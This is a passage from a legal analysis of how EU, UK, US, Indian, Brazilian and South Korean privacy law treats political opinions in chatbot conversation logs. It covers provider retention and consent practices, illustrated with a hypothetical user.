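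One man sued Österreichische Post for €1,000 in damages after it calculated that he had a strong affinity with a particular party. The company had not passed his score to anyone, but he found the score insulting and said that its existence had upset him, damaged his trust and made him feel exposed. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), decided in May 2023, the Court of Justice held that a person seeking compensation under the GDPR must show that a breach caused them damage. The damage need not be financial, and national courts may not require it to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

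In 2025, the Court of Appeal in London also rejected a minimum level of seriousness for data protection claims, in a case about pension statements that an administrator had posted to police officers' old addresses. If OpenAI unlawfully labelled Denise an opponent of immigration, she could therefore claim for real distress under EU or UK law, but not for the label alone. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover €1,000, so a regulator or a group claim would be a bigger threat to the company.

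The Austrian case makes it hard for a provider to defend a political label by calling it a probability, a marketing segment or an "interest". Österreichische Post broke the rules by calculating and keeping party scores, but the rulings against it don't establish that every address or birth date used in the algorithm was also political data.

### The UK regulator's two questions

Under the ICO's narrower guidance, data are special category data if someone could infer a sensitive fact from them with reasonable certainty. If the inference is only possible, or an "educated guess", the data are ordinary, even if the guess is right. But the guess becomes special category data if the company sets out to make it or intends to treat someone differently because of it.

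The ICO illustrates this with surnames. Many surnames suggest a religion or an ethnic origin, and requiring explicit consent for every address book would be absurd. But a company that picks out certain surnames to advertise to people of one religion is processing special category data.

European regulators used to take a similar view. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, published guidance on targeting social media users. In its examples, as summarised by the law firm Bird & Bird, a platform that labels a user "interested in left-wing liberal politics" is processing special category data, whether or not the label is accurate. A platform that holds a lot of data from which someone could infer sensitive facts is not doing so, provided it doesn't draw the inferences itself and takes steps to prevent anyone from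 drawing them or using them for targeting.

This guidance could help OpenAI, which already states in its US policy that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. But the EDPB wrote the guidance before *OT*. The guidance is also hard to reconcile with *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, where the court held that the company's aim doesn't matter, and with the case of a pharmacist who had drawn no inferences. A provider in the EU would be taking a risk by relying on it.

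Unlike courts in the EU, UK courts don't have to follow the Court of Justice's three broad rulings, because all three came after the UK's transition out of the EU ended in December 2020. They may still take the rulings into account. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets ministers add new kinds of data to Article 9 through regulations, so a government that wanted to class chatbot logs as sensitive might be able to do so without a new Act of Parliament.

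The regulator, now called the Information Commission, addressed special category data again in October 2026, when it set out what it expects from developers of generative AI. The main difficulty is with training data. The lawyer Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that none of Article 9's exceptions applies "neatly or generally" to building a model.

### Both tests on Denise's log

The Court of Justice's rulings suggest starting with whether someone could deduce a political opinion, or another trait in Article 9, from an item in the log. It doesn't matter whose trait it is, whether the deduction is correct, or whether OpenAI wants to make it. An item that reveals no such trait by itself may still fall under Article 9's ban if OpenAI collected it in one block with an item that does. Under the ICO's test, the first question is how certain the deduction would be, and OpenAI's purpose matters if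 it would not be very certain.

| Item | Court of Justice | ICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Union agenda | Special category data about Denise and her colleagues | The same |
| Letter against the asylum centre | Special category data | Special category data, because it states a view |
| Question about whether Mill Road floods | Probably special category data | Ordinary data, unless someone uses it to work out her side |
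| Soup recipe | Ordinary data, unless inseparable from the rest | Ordinary data |
| Label "interested in immigration control" | Special category data | Special category data |

The tests agree about the agenda because Article 9 explicitly lists trade union membership, and an agenda for a branch meeting leaves little doubt about who belongs. They also agree about the letter, but for different reasons. Under the ICO's test, the letter's wording makes Denise's view of the centre reasonably certain. How she votes is less certain, so her party would count only as an educated guess unless someone set out to infer it.

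OpenAI might object that Denise could have written the letter for her mother. In the EU this would probably fail, because the pharmacist's customers might also have been buying for someone else, and Article 9 would protect the mother's opinion anyway if the log identified her. In the UK the objection is stronger, because the possibility that Denise wrote for her mother makes the inference about Denise less certain.

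The clearest disagreement is over the flood question. Someone who knew about the Mill Road dispute could guess that Denise was collecting arguments against the centre, though she might equally be thinking of buying a house there. The Court of Justice requires only some degree of probability, but hasn't said how much. The ICO would treat this as a clear example of an educated guess, so OpenAI could store the question as ordinary data but could not use it to build an audience of opponents of the centre.

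Whether Denise's soup question counts as sensitive data depends on how much of her log is treated as one block. She asked it in a separate conversation, and OpenAI stores her conversations under separate titles, so it could presumably treat them separately. A campaigner would reply that OpenAI collects everything through the same chat box and can't tell what a message will contain until she sends it. That argument is stronger for a single conversation that moves from soup to politics than for a year's account history.

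Under the ICO's test, a log could start as ordinary data and become special category data as the user writes more, or when someone releases a better model. In the Reddit study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o guessed partisans' politics much more accurately from all their non-political texts than from one. A single text supports only an educated guess, but a long history gets closer to reasonable certainty. A provider would therefore have to keep testing how much its logs reveal, which would require profiling its users.

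The Court of Justice's test avoids this problem by covering nearly everything from the start, but it is also too broad. Taken literally, it would require an email company to get explicit consent before storing a message about an election, and regulators don't appear to insist on this. The ICO's test is more practical, but it depends on the company's purposes, which outsiders can rarely check. It also protects poorly against theft, because a provider can't know a future thief's purposes when it decides what to store.

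### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus would have narrowed Article 9 to protect most sensitive traits only where data "directly" revealed them. That would have undone *OT* and much of what followed, ending much of this argument in the EU. The Commission dropped the idea from the proposal it published in November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, lists planned GDPR changes that include two new exceptions to Article 9 but no narrower definition of sensitive data. The Council, which represents the member states, has to agree the final law with the European Parliament.

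One of the two new exceptions is for biometric identity checks, and the other is for AI. As ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains, the AI exception would allow special category data, including political views, that end up in training sets. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, for example because it meant rebuilding the model, they could leave the data in but would have to keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

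The member states accepted the idea of an exception but narrowed it. In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objected to any exception for a single technology. By June, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) limited the exception to "incidental and residual" processing. It also excluded from it sensitive data that people provide to an AI system, or that the system acquires directly, while it is in use. An earlier version had mentioned only prompts. The broader exclusion would also cover uploaded files and probably conversations that a device's microphone picks up.

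Denise gave her letter to ChatGPT while using it, so the June draft would not have let OpenAI rely on the new exception to train on the letter. OpenAI would still have needed her explicit consent or another existing exception. The new exception might have covered a copy of the same letter that a developer had unintentionally scraped from the council's website.

The member states agreed their final position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position lets special category data remain in training data only if it is incidental and the company did not collect it deliberately. The company must delete any such data it finds or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. A provider that deliberately trains on users' conversations would have trouble arguing that the political ones are incidental, because people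 regularly mention politics.

The member states also changed their position on ordinary data. The Commission wanted the GDPR to state explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the whole package. Agence Europe (2026) reports that both accepted this provision if it came with safeguards, but that the member states opposed it in their April draft. The member states restored it in their October position.

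noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement published two days after the agreement, called this "digital expropriation". It warned that companies could use whatever people had typed into chats and social media over decades with almost no limits. That goes too far for political data, because legitimate interests are a ground for processing ordinary data and don't lift Article 9's ban. KIberblick also notes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against users' and respect the right to object. But noyb is right that training on ordinary conversations would become legally safer, and this makes it more important whether Denise's letter counts as ordinary data.

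Another part of the package could free some outside companies from the GDPR when they handle logs. The Commission proposed to redefine personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company that couldn't identify the person behind it. Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the two data protection authorities opposed this. The member states kept the old definition but added a rule on pseudonymised data, meaning data from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers. KIberblick explains that such data would not count as personal for an outside company that can't identify anyone from it.

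Suppose OpenAI replaced Denise's name with a number and gave her log to an outside firm for the firm's own research. If the firm couldn't identify her, the GDPR, including Article 9, wouldn't restrict its analysis of the log. The GDPR would apply again if the firm passed the log to someone who could identify her. But people often identify themselves in what they write. A log that mentions a hospital laundry, a union branch and Mill Road could be enough to identify one woman in a market town, and a firm that had read it would find it hard to claim that it couldn't identify her.

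None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the two can begin only after the Parliament does so, and its groups were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Simpler fairer more effective* proposes a more fundamental change, restricting Article 9 to "sensitive processing operations", which resembles the case for regulating uses. EU changes won't automatically apply in the UK.

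### What no court has decided about chat logs

No court in the EU or the UK seems to have ruled on whether a chatbot provider needs an Article 9 exception just to answer a political message and store the conversation. *Lindenapotheke* suggests that it does. A court could avoid this result by relying on *GC and Others*, the search engine case, to hold that a provider's duties depend on what it can realistically know and control. That ruling dates from 2019, so it is still part of UK law, although the higher courts can depart from it.

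The EDPB has already extended the search engine ruling to some AI training. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover only text that private organisations take from the internet. Jameson lists four conditions under which leftover sensitive data may escape the strict ban. The processing must resemble a search engine's, the company must not have meant to collect the data, it must have been truly difficult to predict whether the data would turn up, and the company must take steps to stop the data from spreading.

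A chatbot provider could meet some of these conditions. It can't predict that Denise will mention the asylum centre, and it can keep other people from seeing her log. But it collects her messages deliberately, even if it has no interest in their politics, and a service that saves conversations to her account looks more like email than a search engine. The EDPB would have to extend its reasoning to cover chatbot logs, and it hasn't said that it will.

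The Court of Justice has also become less willing to accept that companies can't check what users give them. *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in December 2025, concerned a false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the person placing each one is the person it describes or has that person's explicit consent. A chatbot provider doesn't publish its logs, so the danger is smaller and a court might require less of it. But a provider can no longer assume that EU law cannot require it to vet users' text in advance.

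The most likely outcome is probably that courts will distinguish between uses of the data. A court could accept that Denise asked for an answer and for the conversation to be shown to her again, and find a lenient way to allow both. Training on the letter, choosing advertisements based on it or turning it into a lasting memory note would be much harder to excuse, because the provider would be reusing political data for purposes beyond her request. This would bring the EU closer to the ICO's approach in practice, though a court would have to explain why Article 9, which makes no such distinction, allows it.

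Data about Denise's colleagues would remain a problem even then, because they didn't ask ChatGPT for anything. The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do for purely personal purposes. That may exempt Denise if she wrote about a friend's politics in a private message, but it doesn't exempt OpenAI. A court might eventually treat other people's data in a chat the way it treats their data in an email.

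## What privacy law in the United States and other countries covers

If Denise lived in the United States, her letter against the asylum centre would usually count as ordinary personal data. Congress has never passed a general privacy law. By June 2026, 23 states had passed their own, but none seems to list political opinions as sensitive. Brazil and South Korea list them, while India's new law has no list of sensitive data.

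### Federal laws for particular records

Most US federal privacy laws cover a single industry or kind of record. CIPL's *Comparison of US State Privacy Laws* (2025) lists separate statutes for banks, health care, schools, credit reports, motor vehicle records and children under 13. None of them gives general protection to an adult's conversations with a chatbot. The health care statute, for example, applies to a patient's doctor, but usually not to OpenAI if the patient tells ChatGPT about the same illness.

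Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has also restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China. It covers health, financial, location, genetic and biometric data but not political data, and it exempts personal communications.

The Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate, generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of people's political speech and other First Amendment activity, with exceptions that include law enforcement. It might stop an agency from building a file on someone out of their chats, but it doesn't restrict what OpenAI keeps.

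### California's list of sensitive data

California's law covers "sensitive personal information", which includes union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, immigration status and health, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *What Is “Personal Information”?*. Political opinions are not on the list. The wording on beliefs and unions closely follows Article 9 of the GDPR, which does include political opinions, so a court would probably conclude that the drafters left them out on purpose.

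The omission is odd because a political scandal helped produce the law. Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, had obtained data about roughly 87 million Facebook users and used it to target messages in the 2016 presidential campaign.

Denise's union agenda would therefore count as sensitive data in California, but her letter probably wouldn't. She could argue that the letter expresses a philosophical belief, but that seems implausible for an objection to one building. The argument would be more plausible for someone who had spent a month defending pacifism to ChatGPT.

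Sensitive status also protects people less in California than in Europe. A company generally doesn't need consent to hold an adult's sensitive data, though people can tell it to limit how it uses them. As Byte Back's *Sensitive Data Chart Maryland* (2024) notes, even this right doesn't apply unless the company collects the data to infer characteristics about people. In effect, California partly regulates data by how companies use them. Since OpenAI says it doesn't use sensitive data to infer characteristics, Denise might be unable to limit how it uses even her agenda.

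### Who receives a message to a chatbot

California also counts the contents of mail, email and text messages as sensitive, unless the business is the intended recipient. This could protect all of Denise's chats without anyone having to decide which were political. The agency's leaflet lists "chats" as an example of messages, though it includes a disclaimer that it does not interpret the law.

The exception probably defeats this argument, because Denise's message goes only to OpenAI's software, which makes OpenAI the intended recipient. She could reply that ChatGPT is only a tool, as the Michigan court held in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. But OpenAI would still have a good argument, because a prompt that isn't addressed to anyone is hard to call an email or a text message.

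The answer could change if the text was not written to the company that holds it. If OpenAI passed Denise's log to a data broker, the broker could hardly claim that she had meant to write to it. If she let a chatbot search her inbox, her neighbours' emails would still be messages to her and not to the provider, even though she gave the chatbot access.

Wiretap law usually lets the recipient of a communication record it, but not an eavesdropper. In 2025 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed against Google over AI software that processed customers' calls to other companies. The judge reasoned that Google could be an eavesdropper if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) warns that a company can comply with California's chatbot safety law and still face a wiretap suit for recording conversations without proper consent.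 The eavesdropping argument applies more readily to a shop's help bot that runs on another company's software than to ChatGPT, whose users deal with the provider directly.

### California's opinion on inferences

California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) concluded that people can therefore demand to see these inferences, even when the company generated them itself. Bonta is the state's attorney general, and his opinions don't bind courts but usually carry weight with them.

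The opinion sets two conditions. The company must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information that the law lists, such as online activity, purchases or public records, and it must use the inference to predict something about the person. A company that works out a full postcode to deliver a parcel, and then deletes it, doesn't meet the second condition. The opinion gives "likely voter" as one example of an inference.

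If OpenAI labelled a Californian named Denise "interested in immigration control", it would therefore have to show her the label if she asked. It could keep its algorithm secret, but to withhold the label as a trade secret, it would have to show that the label was one.

But she might not be able to make OpenAI delete the label. The right to delete covers information that a company collected from the person. In reaching their conclusion, Bonta and Lee stressed that the right to know also covers information collected about the person from elsewhere. A company could use the same distinction to keep the label. The opinion also doesn't cover inferences that nobody has drawn yet.

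Later changes have widened the law a little. A 2024 amendment made clear that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it, which may cover a model that has memorised Denise's letter. Since January 2026, California's regulations have required a risk assessment from companies that use people's presence at certain sensitive places, including political party offices, to infer things about them. A visit to a party's office may therefore get more scrutiny than a typed statement of support for the party. The law still doesn't cover nonprofit organisations, so it probably wouldn't bind a party that obtained the log.

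### The other states

*Oklahoma and Alabama Headline a Busy Spring for Privacy Legislation* (Perkins Coie, 2026) counts Oklahoma and Alabama as the 20th and 21st states with a general consumer privacy law. *New State Privacy Rules Require Businesses to Assess High-Risk Activities* (Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Louisiana and Vermont have since passed theirs. All four laws take effect in 2027 or 2028.

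CIPL compared the earlier state laws in November 2025 and found that all of them protect data on race, religion, sexual orientation, immigration or citizenship status, and genetics or biometrics. Some also protect data on whether someone is a crime victim or transgender. California, Colorado and Connecticut protect measurements of brain activity. Political opinions appear in the comparison only where it describes the GDPR. They are also missing from the long list of protected data in the Vermont General Assembly's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026), one of the broadest of the new laws. The other three new laws follow Virginia's model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide*, and Virginia's law doesn't list political opinions either.

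One likely reason is that legislators use this information to get elected. Many states record which party a voter has registered with and make the list available to campaigns, and classing party affiliation as sensitive would restrict that data.

The states' rules on inferences also leave out political views. Colorado requires consent for inferences about race, religion, health, sex life and citizenship. In July 2026 Maryland extended its definition of sensitive data to anything a company infers about a listed trait. If a provider in Maryland inferred from a Ramadan recipe that a user was Muslim, that inference would be sensitive, but an inference from her letters that she voted Republican would not be.

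People in most of these states can still see, correct and delete ordinary personal data. Connecticut also lets them see inferences about them, and both Connecticut and Vermont will require companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train language models. Vermont's definition of profiling covers predicting a vote, but people can opt out only of profiling that leads to important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. A provider could therefore keep a prediction of Denise's vote as long as it never used it for such a decision.

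A state law that closed the gap might face a constitutional challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing, because it singled out particular speakers and messages. A law against using political data for political messages would be open to the same objection, and political speech gets the strongest protection. A rule that covered every chat log, regardless of topic, would probably be easier to defend.

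### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices without a list of sensitive data. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

The commission's case against Cambridge Analytica shows the limits of the first test. In 2019 the commission found that the firm had deceived Facebook users by telling them that a personality app wouldn't collect their names or other identifying information. The violation was the false promise, so an honest company could have built the same voter profiles without committing that violation.

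In 2024 the FTC relied more on claims of unfairness, in cases against companies that sold location data from people's phones. Its January order against X-Mode required the company to stop customers from linking its data to people at political protests. In December the commission accused Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling information about people's medical decisions, political activities and religious views, derived from their movements. The same day, it announced an order restricting Mobilewalla's use and sale of location data from political gatherings and union offices. Mobilewalla had published an analysis of the age and race of people at the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd.

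The Gravy case is the closest the FTC has come to treating inferred political views as sensitive. But all three companies settled, so no court tested the theory, and the orders bind only those companies. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, agreed that selling precise location data without consent was unlawful but rejected the claim about inferences, arguing that the FTC Act doesn't limit what a company may deduce from data it acquired lawfully. He became chairman in January 2025.

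In Ferguson's view, the FTC could do little about a political label that OpenAI derived from Denise's chats unless OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI's policy on sensitive data may look like such a promise, but it doesn't cover politics if it uses "sensitive data" as state law does.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It also asked how they use and share personal information from users' conversations. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It doesn't appear to have published findings or adopted the presumption that EPIC asked for. Its similar study of social media and video companies took nearly four years.

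### Bills on chatbot conversations

Legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Early in the year, Zweifel-Keegan noted that most dealt with safety and few addressed privacy. The forum's earlier guide, *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), describes data rules that range from encryption requirements to bans on selling logs, and a smaller group that restricts the use of minors' data for training.

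Since 2025, Utah has barred companies that run mental health chatbots from selling or sharing what users type, with some exceptions. The law covers whatever the user writes, so it would protect a political complaint made to a therapy bot, but it would not apply to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The main general proposals had got this far:

| Proposal | What it would do for logs | Latest known step |
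| --- | --- | --- |
| People-First Chatbot Act, US House | Require consent to train on adults' chats, and let users see and delete their logs | Referred to a House committee, 9 July 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act, US Senate | Ban profiling minors and training on their data | Revised text, August 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Limit training, advertising and profiling | Approved by an Assembly committee, 19 October 2026 |
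| Michigan SB 760 | Restrict training and the collection or sharing of data | Passed one chamber |

According to EPIC, the House bill would let individuals, the FTC and state attorneys general sue. California's privacy law lets people sue only over data breaches. The New Jersey bill follows the model by Winters and colleagues. That model would restrict access to logs by police and data buyers, but it would also forbid providers to describe users' chats as confidential, as part of a ban on presenting a chatbot as a licensed professional.

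Other bills use the same categories as the states. In June 2026, members of Congress proposed banning the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). The Perkins Coie summary also mentions a general federal privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, but in June Charfoos and colleagues still considered a federal law unlikely.

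State bills face opposition from companies and the White House. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products. A December 2025 presidential order called for a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In February 2026, the White House sent Utah legislators a letter opposing an AI transparency bill. JD Supra describes the letter as the first known case of such direct pressure.

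### India, Brazil and South Korea

A 2019 bill in India listed "religious or political belief or affiliation" as sensitive data, but the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no sensitive category and applies the same basic rules to all digital personal data. Companies need consent or one of a few permitted grounds to process it, and they can't rely on general "legitimate interests" as they can in Europe. One permitted ground covers data that a person volunteers for a particular purpose, which seems to fit a request for help with a letter. Training a model on the letter would probably need consent, whether or not the letter was political.

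India's act does, however, let the government place extra duties on certain companies, after considering factors that must include the sensitivity of their data and the "risk to electoral democracy". A large chatbot provider could qualify. But under rules issued in November 2025, most of the act's duties don't begin until May 2027, so India's new data protection board hasn't yet been able to apply them to chat logs.

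Brazil's law is much closer to the GDPR. It lists political opinions and membership of political organisations as sensitive, and companies need specific, prominent consent to process this data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The same restrictions apply to any processing that reveals sensitive data and may harm the person. A political label inferred from Denise's questions about soup and hunting would therefore be covered, but only if it could harm her.

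In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. One of its objections was that Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, which Brazilian law doesn't accept for sensitive data such as political opinions. The authority lifted the suspension in August after Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier to object. It doesn't seem to have applied the rule on political opinions to private conversations with a chatbot.

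South Korea's privacy law treats ideology, political views and joining or leaving a party or union as sensitive data. A company needs separate consent to process such data unless a statute allows it. In November 2024 the country's privacy commission fined Meta about 21.6 billion won (roughly $15 million) for collecting information about the religion, political views or same-sex marriages of about 980,000 Facebook users without proper consent. Meta had also sorted users into sensitive advertising topics by analysing the pages they liked and the advertisements they clicked. The commission would probably be no more lenient with a chatbot provider that did the same with conversations.

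The Korean commission has also handled cases involving message logs. In 2021 it fined Scatter Lab, which had trained a chatbot called Iruda on billions of private messages from the messaging app KakaoTalk. It found, among other things, that the company had failed to get separate consent for information about people's sex lives. In 2025 it found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had sent what Korean users typed into its chatbot to another Chinese firm without their consent, and it recommended that DeepSeek have the text destroyed. Neither decision depended on whether the messages contained political opinions. In the DeepSeek case, the commission relied on general rules about consent and transfers abroad, so it did not need to consider what users had written about.

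## What users agree to, how long logs are kept and who reads them

A person who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's terms with a click and may not look at the settings again. Where the law treats political opinions as sensitive, a company usually needs consent to process them, but chatbot providers seldom ask for it. They usually turn features on by default and leave users to turn them off.

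### Default settings

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford compared the terms of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They read 28 documents, most of them as they stood in May 2025, and coded them by hand against principles drawn mainly from California's privacy law. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, but a notice inside its Nova chatbot told users that the company might keep their interactions and use them to improve its models.

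Nearly every company described some of its practices in separate notices and help pages, so someone who read only the main privacy policies would have missed a good deal. OpenAI spread the relevant facts over six documents. The study shows what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they did.

Several settings have changed since then. The table's entries for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic draw on both the study and the companies' own pages, while those for Meta and Microsoft date from May 2025.

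| Provider | Training on chats | Memory | Automatic deletion of saved chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | On unless the user opts out | On by default in 2025 | None |
| Google | On unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | By consent in the EU and UK | After 18 months, unless the user changes it |
| Anthropic | User must choose a setting | Not specified in 2025 | After five years, if the user allows training |
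| Meta | On, with no clear way to opt out | Offered | None |
| Microsoft | On unless the user opts out | On by default | Yes |

These settings apply to consumer accounts. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on chats from its business and education plans. If a council officer pasted Denise's letter into ChatGPT Enterprise to summarise it, OpenAI wouldn't train on that copy, though it could train on the copy in Denise's own account.

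Anthropic used to train only on the chats of people who had opted in. In August 2025 it asked all users to choose a training setting, and existing users who hadn't chosen by 8 October couldn't continue using Claude until they did (Anthropic, 2025). The pop-up showed the switch already turned on, and King and colleagues count Anthropic among the companies that train by default. People could turn the switch off and keep the service, which is in Anthropic's favour because, under the GDPR, consent is suspect when a company makes a service depend on it. But the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box isn't consent. In the EU, Anthropic would therefore need another legal ground for training on the chats of people who clicked through, and there is hardly any other ground for using data about political opinions.

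None of the five companies in the table appears to ask for explicit consent to process political opinions. Google comes closest. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), it relies on its contract with European users to answer their prompts, on legitimate interests to train models, and on consent for Memory. It also warns users that Memory may use "sensitive info" from chats to personalise answers. That wording is probably too vague for the ICO, because it doesn't tell users that "sensitive info" includes their political opinions.

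Microsoft was the only company in the study that described removing sensitive personal data from chats before training on them. This protects political opinions only if Microsoft's definition of sensitive data includes them, and US state laws do not count them as sensitive.

### Consent to guesses nobody has made yet

Suppose OpenAI did ask Denise, and she agreed to let it analyse her political views. Her consent could still be valid even though she couldn't know what the software would conclude, since people agree to blood tests without knowing the results. But it would cover only the analysis she agreed to, just as a patient who agrees to a cholesterol test hasn't agreed to let the laboratory look for an inherited disease in the same blood.

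Similarly, explicit consent under the GDPR covers only the purposes the company specified. Denise could agree to let OpenAI estimate her views on immigration to suggest news articles. But she couldn't give valid consent to "insights from your conversations", because that wording leaves out what OpenAI will try to learn and why.

A model released in 2029 may work out things from her 2026 letter that no one could have described to her when she agreed. OpenAI would have to ask her again, but would do so only if it knew it was about to make a new kind of inference. A chatbot can also adapt an answer to a guess about the user's politics without recording the guess, as seems to have happened with some of the students in Jain and colleagues' experiment. It is hard to see when a provider would ask for consent to that.

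The GDPR also lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires companies to make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. OpenAI could delete a label from Denise's account, but it couldn't undo whatever it had already shown her or kept from her because of it.

Providers could at least ask users before saving a political note about them. Before ChatGPT saved the note "Denise is campaigning against the asylum centre", it could show her the note and ask whether to keep it, so she could read what she was agreeing to. Frequent questions would annoy people, but political notes are rare enough that most users would seldom be asked. At present, users mostly have to find such notes afterwards and delete them.

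### Retention periods

The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's notice, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and other Anthropic pages. The figures for flagged Claude chats date from 2024 and may have changed.

| Chatbot | Kind of log | How long the provider keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Saved chat | Until the user deletes it |
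| ChatGPT | Deleted chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats already separated from the account |
| ChatGPT | Temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini | Saved chat | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Gemini | Temporary chat, or any chat with "Keep activity" off | 72 hours |
| Gemini | Chat that a human reviewer has read | Up to three years, even if the user deletes it |
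| Claude | Chat of a user who allows training | Five years |
| Claude | Deleted chat | Up to 30 days |
| Claude | Chat flagged by safety software | Up to two years, with the safety scores kept for seven |

Defaults matter because most people never change them. The user in the earlier estimate has 500 conversations a year, about 3.3% of them political. An 18-month limit would leave about 25 political conversations in storage at any time, and a five-year limit would leave more than 80. With no limit, the number grows for as long as the account exists.

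How long Anthropic keeps a user's chats depends on whether the user allows training on them. King and colleagues report that it keeps chats for 30 days if users refuse training and for five years otherwise. Users can't allow training and also choose the shorter period for their political arguments, although they can delete chats one by one.

Neither OpenAI nor Google gives a fixed period for how long it keeps chats for security reasons. These chats probably include some political venting, because safety filters can mistake it for threats. A provider may therefore keep users' angriest messages the longest, including ones they have deleted.

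### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose Denise has second thoughts about her letter and deletes the conversation. If ChatGPT had saved a memory of her campaign, the memory could survive. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the software stores saved memories separately from chats. To remove the campaign completely, she would have to:

1. delete the conversation, and any other chat that mentions the campaign;
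2. delete the saved memory;
3. delete any copy of the letter from the file library in her account;
4. deal with any connected app, such as Gmail, that contains the letter.

ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes the chatbot less likely to bring a subject up but doesn't delete the information. Denise can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI notes that the summary may leave details out. If she turns Memory off but keeps her old chats, ChatGPT can create new notes from those chats when she turns Memory back on.

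Deleting a Gemini chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise later answers, but if a reviewer has read the chat, Google keeps that copy for up to three years. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects users from the reviewers, but it also means that deleting a chat from the account doesn't remove the reviewed copy. Similarly, deleting a chat from an OpenAI account doesn't remove data that OpenAI has already separated from the account.

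OpenAI can't simply delete Denise's letter from a trained model, because each text used in training slightly changes a very large set of numbers inside the model and isn't stored there as a file. OpenAI could train a new model without the letter, but no company is likely to do that for one user. Opting out only affects future training. The chance that a model would repeat her letter to a stranger is probably small, since models mainly memorise text that occurs many times in their training data. For most people, the leftover notes and copies are a bigger risk than the model.

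### What European law has required

The GDPR's storage limitation rule lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purposes require, but doesn't set a number of months. OpenAI can argue that it keeps Denise's chats so that she can reread them, which is a reasonable purpose while she uses the account. The argument is weaker if she hasn't logged in for five years.

*Schrems v Meta* limited the use of old data for advertising. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who founded noyb, complained that Meta had stored data about him indefinitely. Among other things, he had received an advertisement for a politician because Meta's analysis found him similar to people who had "liked" her. In *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (2024), Rantos advised the Court of Justice that using personal data for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type by definition breached the GDPR. But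 he thought that judges couldn't invent a fixed retention period, and that the national court should decide what was proportionate. The Court of Justice agreed in October 2024 that such unlimited use is unlawful.

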